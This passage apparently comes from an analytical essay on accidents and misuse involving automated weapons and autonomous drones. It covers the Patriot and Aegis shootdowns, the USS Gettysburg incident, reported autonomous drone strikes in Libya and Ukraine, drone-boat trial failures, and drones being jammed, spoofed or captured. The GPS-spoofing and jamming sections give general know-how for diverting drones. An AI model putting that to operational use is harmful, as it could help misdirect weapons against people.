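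This is the clearest example of unauthorised use among the American cases, because an order to prepare triggered a launch. The false track was an error, but the system launched the missile as designed. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this finding hindsight and says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

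A Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that the problem had already appeared in training exercises. The task force wrote that it remained "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Ding adds that pilots had been afraid to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

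### The South African gun, 2007

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured about fourteen during an exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. A fire-control computer can aim the gun, which has two 35 mm barrels. An army spokesman said at the time that the gun appeared to have jammed before it opened fire uncontrollably. The barrels together fire about 18 rounds a second, so even if a soldier had reached the controls in five seconds, the gun would already have fired about 90 rounds.

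The cause is disputed. Early press reports suggested a possible computer fault, but the defence ministry later blamed a sheared pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. If the ministry was right, software had little to do with the accident, and the frequent description of it as a robot turning on its masters is wrong. The accident still helps show how much damage such a weapon could do, because nobody ordered the gun to fire on the soldiers and nobody could stop it in time. But there is much less public evidence than for the American cases, so it offers only weak support for an argument about automation.

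### USS Gettysburg, 2024

At about 11.25 p.m. GMT on 21 December 2024 (22 December local time), the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the ships and aircraft of the carrier's strike group. It carried the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many of the conclusions blacked out.

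A ship has several ways to recognise its own side's aircraft. It can query their transponders with its Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* describes how each aircraft on the Link 16 data link also sends out its identity and position automatically. Radar operators can compare what they see with the flight plan and ask the carrier or a radar aircraft overhead. All of these checks were weak on the Gettysburg that night.

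The IFF had been unreliable for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the screens, who told investigators that old replies stayed on the display, some replies did not appear, and others did not match the tracks that the ships share. Link 16 had also degraded over those weeks. Air Force Times (2025) reports that it failed completely that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. It was working again more than two hours before the shooting, but the investigators still listed a problem with its position messages among the ship's deficiencies.

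The flight plan didn't help much either. The carrier launched air strikes on Yemen's Houthi forces at about 5 p.m., but nobody from the Gettysburg had helped plan them. The air-defence plan for the night had not been fully approved and had not reached every unit. The Houthis then fired back sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors. As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser came to believe that all the aircraft had landed.

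A new watch then took over in the combat information centre, where the crew run the ship's defences. Around the same time, the crew reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before they fired. The radar aircraft overhead, an E-2D Hawkeye, also had a radar fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watchstanders didn't know the IFF was malfunctioning, so the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. They mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

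A crew that does not know its IFF is faulty will read too much into a missing reply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crew thinks a fast inbound object is equally likely to be a friendly jet or an enemy missile. If the IFF gets a reply from 99 friendly aircraft in 100, no reply leaves only about a 1 per cent chance that the object is friendly. If the IFF is so faulty that it misses half of all friendly aircraft, no reply leaves a 33 per cent chance. The screen looks the same in both cases, which is why the watch change mattered so much. The new watch inherited the faulty equipment without the warning that should have made them doubt it.

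The Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute. The crew of the first jet assumed the missile was meant for a Houthi drone until they saw it turn towards them, and ejected just before it struck. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the other missile passed about 100 feet away, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to hold or cease fire.

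Both airmen ejected and survived with minor injuries. The Navy did not disclose what the jet was worth, but it valued another F/A-18F lost on the same deployment at $60 million.

The investigators held the captain responsible. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also concluded that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025.

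Accounts differ on how far the equipment was to blame. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) is a short summary that lists poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, but does not mention equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the radar and IFF malfunctions. TWZ quotes the investigators on the faulty IFF and Link 16, so the Navy's summary seems incomplete. Most likely, no fault made the ship fire by itself, but several faults hid the jets' identity from the people who decided to fire.

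At least one of the IFF problems existed across the fleet, according to a Navy officer who told reporters it "was not just a cruiser issue". It therefore can't explain by itself why the Gettysburg fired. Another officer said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies.

Training probably explains part of the difference. The cruiser had sailed with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of tanker ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. Sailors also hadn't properly reported the equipment failures up the chain of command.

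### Friendly fire in 2026

American forces have lost more aircraft to friendly fire in the war with Iran, though these losses may have little to do with automated air defences. On 2 March 2026, three F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". People familiar with the episode told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*), and Air Force Times (2026) later reported this as fact. Nobody has fully explained in public why the Kuwaitis misidentified the jets, as Valduga (2026) noted in September in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*.

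On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary finding is "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, and a full investigation is under way. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an unnamed official confirmed that American forces had fired on it. The Pentagon has announced that it will now use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". There is no public evidence yet that automation played a part in either the Kuwaiti or the Hormuz case.

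### Trusting the machine too much

Hawley accuses the Army of trusting Patriot naively, failing to prepare crews to oversee automatic operation, and refusing to accept that supervising a weapon is a different job from operating one. An operator who authorises each shot has to follow the air picture, whereas a supervisor may watch the system work correctly for days and then have to spot an error within seconds. Major General Michael Vane described the Patriot crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and wanted to know how to keep them alert.

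Patriot's design made the job harder. Its automatic mode was close to all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence the system's choices. Putting the launchers on standby was an attempt to add such a point, but it failed because the director either did not know or did not remember what the rest of the system would do once a launcher was ready.

The Gettysburg's crew relied too much on the absence of a signal, and investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working. The Vincennes crew made nearly the opposite mistake by reporting the wrong altitude when their computer had the right one. Teaching crews to distrust automation might have saved the Tornado, but it could have made matters worse on the Vincennes. Crews need to know when to trust the system, which depends on whether it clearly shows what it is doing and which parts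 have failed.

The Defense Science Board task force wanted Patriot operators to have more control over firing. Ding doubts that this alone would have prevented the 2003 shootdowns. Operators given a wrong identification and one minute to act have little basis for a better decision.

### Three explanations

According to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, accidents are unavoidable in some systems. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. The usual remedies conflict, because tight coupling requires central control to keep a small mishap from spreading, while complexity requires people on the spot who understand the system and can improvise. Ding gives the example of a false alarm in 1979, when American warning computers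 reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. Training data had entered the system at the same time as a brief circuit failure in a ground station.

This theory fits the 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18 very well, because the false missile track came from radars interfering with one another and the launch followed within moments. It also fits the Vincennes case if Dotterway's account of the track numbers is correct. It fits the Tornado case less well, because testers already knew that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operator training.

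The Gettysburg case only partly supports the theory. The coincidence of the helicopter, the watch change and the Hawkeye's radar fault would have been hard to predict. But the IFF had been failing for weeks, and the investigators believed people had enough time to prevent the shooting, which suggests the system was not so tightly coupled. The theory is also hard to disprove, because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often.

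Researchers who study high-reliability organisations disagree that such accidents are inevitable. They point to groups that have run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents, including the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines. They say these groups learn from small failures, defer to whoever has the most expertise and let experienced operators depart from procedure when safety requires it.

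The Navy's own explanation of the Gettysburg shootdown is close to this theory. The investigators concluded that there was no "forceful backup", the Navy's phrase for sailors speaking up and insisting when they see an officer about to make a mistake. The failure is awkward for the theory, though, because it occurred in a carrier strike group, close to one of the theory's model organisations. One possible reason is that much of the original research covered flight operations outside combat, where other goals competed less with safety.

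Experience also mattered on the Vincennes. A fellow officer said that the tactical officer who directed the ship's weapons used his screen as a place to stick notes. But even an expert crew probably couldn't have made up for every flaw in the displays. The freedom to depart from procedure can also cause harm. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors. Its captain had got used to running the navigation system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards, partly because he didn't understand some of the system's automated functions.

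Ding traces the accidents to how contractors developed the software years earlier. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials first fix the requirements and the contractor then designs, builds and tests it. The people who will use the software mostly see it near the end, when it is expensive to change. Ding argues that this causes accidents in three ways: crews get confusing displays, developers do not learn how crews will really use the system, and known faults remain because it is too late to redesign anything.

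The Vincennes case directly supports the first of these. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier systems of the same kind. In the 1970s he argued for an indicator that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. He says the Navy's representatives came back for only one meeting of a few hours on the whole requirements document.

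Jaffe's account needs some caution because he is recalling a dispute in which he turned out to be right. Auditors from GAO, then the General Accounting Office, provide stronger evidence because they interviewed people between September 1987 and March 1988, before the shootdown. They reported that Aegis crews in tests could work out roughly the timing, direction and type of an attack. Yet the 153-page official investigation of the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

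The Patriot's history supports the rest of Ding's argument. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The battery's computer had lost precision after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The battery failed to fire, unlike in the shootdowns of 2003, but the failure was caused by the same gap between developers and crews. Hawley also recalls a Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already paid for it.

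The Gettysburg shootdown happened two months after Ding's article appeared, so it offers a fresh test of the article's theory. The fleet-wide software faults fit the theory. But there is little public evidence on how sailors and contractors worked together on the software, and officers praised the contractors for correcting it quickly after the accident. This suggests that the faults persisted more because nobody had made them a priority than because redesign was too hard. On present evidence, high-reliability theory explains more of the Gettysburg accident than the software account does, although the software account explains more of Patriot's record.

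Ding also selected accidents and traced their causes. That method can show that poor development contributed, but not how many systems built the same way worked safely. The one success in the study is a flight-planning tool that an Air Force software team built with constant advice from users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the US military planned 2,627 flights, and the team repaired an overloaded version of the tool within 12 hours. The tool did not control weapons, and Ding accepts that the evacuation was a single mission.

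### People, automation and missing totals

On both cruisers, a person gave the order to fire, and a person's order released the missile that hit the Navy jet in 2003. Aegis and Patriot were automated systems that followed fixed rules, and in most of these accidents they were providing advice to a crew or carrying out its orders. Their record is good evidence of how people and automated weapons fail together, but weaker evidence of how a drone might fail when it chooses its own targets with nobody watching. Removing the crew would prevent mistakes like the misread altitude on the Vincennes, but it would also remove the hesitation that may have spared the third jet near the Gettysburg.

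The investigations have gaps too. Ding points out that military officers usually staff the boards of inquiry and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials, which could make crews look more at fault than they were. The Navy also withheld the names and punishments of those it disciplined over the Gettysburg.

No armed force publishes a full count of the engagements that went right, and this is the largest gap in the data. The closest to a full count is for Patriot in 2003, but sources differ on the figures. Hawley counts two friendly-fire shootdowns in 11 engagements. Ding counts three incidents in 12, including the F-16 that Patriot's radar locked on to but no Patriot missile hit. If Hawley's count were a random sample, the true friendly-fire rate could be between about 2 and 52 per cent of engagements. The error rate per aircraft would be far lower, because neither count includes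 the friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked and correctly left alone.

Air Force Times reported that Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships in the Red Sea more than 200 times since October 2023. To calculate an error rate, researchers would also need to know how many missiles the ships fired and how many friendly aircraft their crews identified correctly.

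## Autonomous drones in combat and in trials

In most of the accidents described so far, a crew was watching the weapon and could have stopped it. There is much less public evidence about drones that choose a target when nobody is watching. It consists mainly of one disputed report from Libya, two reports from Ukraine and a handful of trials.

News coverage of autonomous drones often confuses three different events. Suppose a brigade allows a sergeant to send a drone against trucks on a certain road. If the drone's software mistakes an ambulance for a truck and the drone hits it, the launch was authorised but the target was unforeseen. If the brigade had forbidden launches without a pilot and the sergeant sent the drone anyway, the sergeant breached orders, even if the drone hit the right truck. If the drone flies past the end of the road and does not respond to a command to return, its operators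 have lost control of it. A drone built without a radio doesn't quite fit this last case, because its owner chose before launch to give up the ability to recall it.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. It became famous through United Nations (2021), a report by a panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. The panel reported that forces of the UN-backed Government of National Accord routed the troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. It said that larger combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

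This wording does not specify which weapon hit which convoy. A drone that can attack without a radio link may still have had one. The panel attributed no deaths to the Kargu-2 in this passage. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. James Vincent applied the phrase to the troops in a 2021 article for The Verge, though he otherwise read the report cautiously. Rešlová reprints the article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the Red Cross.

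The sources behind the claim are hard to check. For the whole passage, the panel cited confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published analyses and social media. Aviation Week's *UN* traces the claim to a single confidential source, but the panel cited that source for a sentence about jamming. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, from the French military site Theatrum Belli, says the panel worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic. The article also questions whether anyone could know the drones were flying autonomously without intercepting their radio traffic. The panel was investigating arms shipments, so it had little reason to reconstruct individual strikes.

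The manufacturer, STM, had advertised that the Kargu-2 used onboard machine learning against targets such as vehicles and people, a claim it had a commercial reason to make. After the report came out, STM had a political reason to deny that the drone could strike autonomously, and it did so, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

Stop Killer Robots took the report as proof, writing in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* that the UN had revealed the use of autonomous weapons. Two experts Vincent interviewed were less sure. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used that way, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald's doubt seems the better reading. Somebody programmed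 and launched the drones, but it is unknown what they instructed the drones to do, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone disobeyed orders or lost control.

Kallenborn also explained that the Kargu-2 attracted more attention than the Harpy because a drone that recognises people by their appearance could mistake a child walking down a street for a soldier. The Harpy hunts radars, which a child does not carry.

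### The ten-drone test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist published a more specific claim from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), the drones had instructions to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then enter "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones then flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

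The public evidence for the test is one man's account. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, Kokhanovskyy said that Aero Center had not taken part in the project but that he knew of it at first hand. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Whoever watched the footage from the piloted drones had to infer what had killed the soldiers, and artillery and ordinary drones were also killing people on that front.

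Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the subject. Small Wars Journal reports that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that will need a human only at the last step. At the press event where he spoke, officials said the government was talking to defence companies about looser rules on autonomy. None of this makes the story false, and he risked embarrassing his hosts at the Ukrainian embassy by claiming to have broken a taboo.

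If the account is right, people chose the area and the time, and decided in advance that anything the drones found there was a target. Under such broad permission, the drones could hardly exceed their authority unless they left the area. In that case, the soldiers' deaths were authorised, although nobody had chosen those soldiers individually. An owner can always reduce the number of unauthorised attacks by broadening what it authorises, but this does not make anyone near the drones safer.

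It is less clear whether the people who launched the drones were following orders. Ukraine currently bans the use of AI in the final stage of attacks on people, according to defence-industry sources cited by New Scientist and relayed by dev.ua. Kokhanovskyy said existing limits had kept the project from going further. If the ban already applied in 2024 and nobody senior had granted an exception, the test breached orders. But dev.ua attributes the test to the Ukrainian military, which makes it more likely that the test was approved.

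The set-up also carried a risk of friendly fire, which InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) mentions along with the risk to civilians. Kokhanovskyy did not explain what triggered the search. If it was only a ten-minute timer, a drone that normally covers four kilometres in that time would cover about 2.3 kilometres against a headwind of 10 km/h. It would then begin to attack everything it saw, possibly while still over its own side's trenches. A switch based on position would avoid this, but only if the drone computed its position correctly under jamming.

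### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. In August the New York Times reported that the drone had been flying without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the report, which relies on Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage.

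This case has far more physical evidence than the other two. The drone flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. One computer was unencrypted, so the experts could view its stored images of the terrain, which would help a drone stay on its route. They also examined the code and said it showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article did not show wreckage from the one that killed the three civilians.

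The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The terrain images explain only how the drone could navigate. The claim that it chose its own target therefore rests mainly on the code and on the Ukrainian experts' reading of it.

According to The Insider, operators had sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where its software was supposed to find the propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching them, so the immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been a flying error. There is no sign that the software mistook the victims for a target.

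Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Whether they are right depends on what counts as the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But they also selected a single petrol station. Under the American directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if a person has chosen a target that specific. The station could count as the target, and the tank as only the aim point. On that reading, the drone near Bakhmut was much more autonomous than the one in Zaporizhzhia, though the evidence for it is weaker.

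As far as anyone outside Russia knows, the launch was authorised and the result was unforeseen, at least in its details. No source suggests that the operators disobeyed orders. An explosion at a petrol station in a city was likely to kill civilians, however well the drone flew. The operators could not have stopped the drone after launch, because they or their superiors had chosen one without a radio.

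### Reading a decision from wreckage

After the USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet, investigators could question the sailors who had been at the screens. An attack by a drone without a communications link leaves less evidence, because the drone sends no data back and the explosion usually destroys its memory. Small Wars Journal warns that such attacks may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny. The airframe gives little indication of whether the drone selected its own target. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 that does so looks "exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

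Even an intact computer may not reveal why a drone dived at a particular object. An expert can learn from the code that the drone was meant to recognise propane tanks, but to explain the dive, the expert would also need the pictures from its last seconds and the labels that the software gave them. The drones that survive for inspection are also unrepresentative, since they are often the ones that failed to explode.

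Both sides in a war also have reasons to exaggerate. Ukraine benefits if its allies see Russian drones as reckless and clamp down on the resale of Nvidia chips. Drone makers on either side can attract customers with stories about lethal autonomy. Where only one side has examined the evidence, as in Zaporizhzhia, outsiders should give more weight to what reporters could photograph than to what officials said the code contained.

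### Trials in which control failed

Armed forces have little reason to publish failed trials, so the best-known recent ones became public through unnamed sources and videos that Reuters obtained. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. Officials were still trying to fix the software fault when another boat hit the stalled one from the right. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact. The moving boat went over the other's deck and landed in the water on the far side. The Reuters report, carried by Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), gives no figure for the damage.

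A few weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain overboard. Rescuers pulled him from the water, and he declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The boats in the collision came from two rival firms, Saronic and BlackSea, and L3Harris supplied software that controlled some of the vessels in the programme. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and there is no public finding that it was at fault.

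Of the cases in this section, these two accidents come closest to real loss of control. The collision also shows how little a supervisor can do once two things go wrong together. A stalled boat is fairly harmless by itself, and the officials knew about this one, but fixing it did not stop the boat that was still moving. Neither accident involved weapons fire, so neither was an unauthorised use of force, but a fault in the connection between a boat and its autonomy software could also affect an armed boat.

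The Navy has not released a count of successful runs, so the accidents do not show how often such boats fail. In April 2025 its drone-boat office had announced a successful demonstration of software for the BlackSea boats. Trials are also meant to reveal failures before the boats are used in a war. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and could not do.

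Some trials now take place in combat, exposing people who live in the test area to much the same danger as any other attack. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in waves of attacks over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Several drones in the July attack failed to detonate, which left Ukraine with nearly complete copies to study. Ukrainian forces are running their own tests in occupied Crimea with systems that select targets independently, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported any deaths from them.

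### The case for onboard targeting

Advocates of onboard targeting usually start with jamming, because a pilot who loses the radio link can no longer see through the drone's camera. The UN panel reported that a Turkish jammer had neutralised Haftar's combat and small reconnaissance drones in Libya. The dev.ua report points out that the drones over Zaporizhzhia had no link for Ukrainian forces to jam or take over. Fedorov expected Russia to eventually counter Ukraine's current medium-range drones. In an interview reported in dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026), he called for a next step in which "cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them".

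The other main arguments for autonomy are speed and numbers. A person who must approve each shot takes time to look and decide, and a pilot normally flies one drone at a time. In Kokhanovskyy's account, the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut needed no pilots after takeoff, whereas piloted ones would have needed about ten. Firstpost relays a Wall Street Journal report of three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position at night and coordinated among themselves when to strike. American commanders want swarms of air and sea drones to slow a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait. Admiral Jim Kilby, then acting head of the US Navy, said drone boats would extend the fleet's reach and make it more effective in combat.

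Jamming is a strong argument for autonomy in drones, but it often justifies less autonomy than its advocates want. Both armies in Ukraine already use, on a large scale, drones that need an operator to pick a target on the screen and then use machine vision to stay pointed at it for the last stretch. This is enough if the jamming begins only near the target, and the weapon stays semi-autonomous. Letting the drone select its own target helps when the link fails before the operator has seen one, or when an army has more drones than pilots.

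Removing a drone's radio receiver prevents an enemy from taking it over with false commands, but it also prevents the owner from calling the drone back if a school bus stops beside the target.

### Objections from soldiers and humanitarian bodies

Some soldiers accept these advantages at sea or in the air but not on the ground. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He gave permission to fire, the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

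Ramos thinks that software comparing the reports might have helped him. He objects to letting it make the decision, because in close combat a soldier has to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos doubts that more data will enable a machine to tell which. His example also supports the case for letting software decide, since an experienced officer with good information made the mistake. It is better evidence for his point about responsibility, because he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no drone can do.

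A Ukrainian commander expressed a similar view after Kokhanovskyy's claim became public. InternetUA reports that the commander's pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions, and that he stressed the need to avoid civilian casualties.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects to how these weapons work, even when they work properly. In a 2021 statement at UN treaty talks, which Rešlová reproduces, the ICRC said the user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. The weapon responds to a "target profile", a general description of a type of object or person. The ICRC wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to military objects, short periods and places without civilians. It believed armies already used such weapons roughly within these limits. The test near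 Bakhmut, as Kokhanovskyy described it, would have broken the proposed ban on targeting people. The Zaporizhzhia drone was looking for tanks of gas, but its operators had sent it into a city.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the fair comparison is with human soldiers, who also kill the wrong people. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out this argument in 2013 and conceded that human conduct is "not always a very high standard". To test the argument, researchers would need error rates for piloted and autonomous drones on similar missions. Public accounts of the Bakhmut test do not even include how many of the ten drones hit anything.

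## Weapons captured, misdirected or misused by people without authority

An intruder can reach a weapon through its radio link, navigation signals, software, maintenance equipment or the people who work on it. Removing the radio link blocks only the first of these routes. The control an intruder gains varies widely. Watching a drone's video gives no control, and jamming its radio can cut off the pilot but doesn't let the intruder steer. False navigation signals can push the drone off course, and capturing it gives the intruder the machine itself. An intruder with full command can do anything the owner could, including open fire. The evidence for full command comes mostly from tests, and for the lesser kinds of interference mostly from wars.

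### Watching and jamming

A drone sends its video to the ground by radio, and if the owner hasn't encrypted it, anyone in range with a suitable receiver can watch. In December 2009 American officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to record video from US drones. There was no evidence that the militants had controlled a drone or its weapons. Watching the video can still affect whom a strike kills. If a group sees that a drone is circling its safe house, it can leave, and the missile may hit whoever moves in next.

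Jamming gives an intruder slightly more influence, because it can trigger whatever the designers programmed the drone to do when it loses its link. The drone may hover, land, fly home or carry on. If they programmed it to start searching for targets by itself, an enemy with a jammer can decide when that search begins. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues accept in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that better design can't prevent jamming, because nobody can control who transmits on the radio spectrum. They required only that their drones reject unauthorised commands and switch to a planned routine when the link failed.

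### Spoofing

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals from several satellites. If it accepts imitations of those signals, it calculates a false position, and the autopilot then corrects an error that doesn't exist. For example, if the false signals make a hovering drone appear to be rising, the autopilot makes it descend.

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes using false GPS signals to misdirect a real aircraft. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited the team's University of Texas laboratory to run a test at White Sands Missile Range on 19 June 2012. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an unmodified ten-pound unmanned helicopter of a kind used by police forces. It hovered about 60 feet above the ground, some 620 metres from the transmitter. In the last three demonstrations, the team forced it sharply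 downwards. Across the tests at White Sands and at the university, the team briefly controlled its movement in all three dimensions.

The researchers knew where the helicopter was and had a safety pilot ready to stop it from drifting out of control, advantages that an enemy would lack. They found it easy to make a spoofed drone crash but difficult to steer one precisely, because the spoofer must know the drone's true position at every moment and predict how its autopilot will respond. The helicopter also relied on civilian GPS signals, whereas military receivers can use encrypted ones that are much harder to imitate. Although the test is strong evidence that a spoofer can divert a civilian drone, it is therefore only weak evidence that a spoofer could guide a stolen weapon to a chosen target.

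Both sides in Ukraine now divert each other's drones on a large scale. Ukraine's air force said that Russia launched 188 drones on one night in November 2024, of which about half disappeared from its tracking and five headed for Belarus, a Russian ally. The air force attributed the disappearances to electronic warfare, though some of the drones may have been decoys that ran out of fuel. A drone that strays into Belarus is no longer following its owner's orders, but Ukraine does not control it either. If it carries a live warhead, it may land on people whom neither side meant to hit.

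### Capture

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, an unarmed American surveillance drone that the CIA was operating. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's links to its operators, which made it fly home by GPS, and had then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran. The drone had only minor damage to its undercarriage, which is consistent with a rough landing.

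Shepard and colleagues consider the Iranian account highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Some experts suggested that it might have fallen back on civilian signals when Iran jammed the military ones, but this could have happened only if its designers had allowed it. It is also possible that the drone malfunctioned and Iran simply collected it. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* notes that neither the CIA nor the Department of Defense had explained how Iran got the drone intact. Iran certainly held the aircraft, but it has not proved that it took control of it in flight.

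A captor can copy a weapon, study its software, search for inputs that make it fail, or use it. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides repair quadcopters that have fallen nearby and fly them again. This is the simplest way to turn a weapon on its owner, because a captor who installs a new flight computer no longer needs the owner's codes. But it is slow, because someone has to find and repair each drone by hand. The owner loses much more if the captor finds a flaw or a secret code that every other copy shares, as might happen with the unexploded Russian drones from Zaporizhzhia.

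### Full command: the American audits

An intruder usually has to break into the computers that run a weapon to gain full command of it. Much of the public evidence on how hard this is comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit of the Department of Defense's test reports from 2012 to 2017. In these tests, teams working for the department tried to break into weapon systems still in development. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing had flaws serious enough to threaten their missions.

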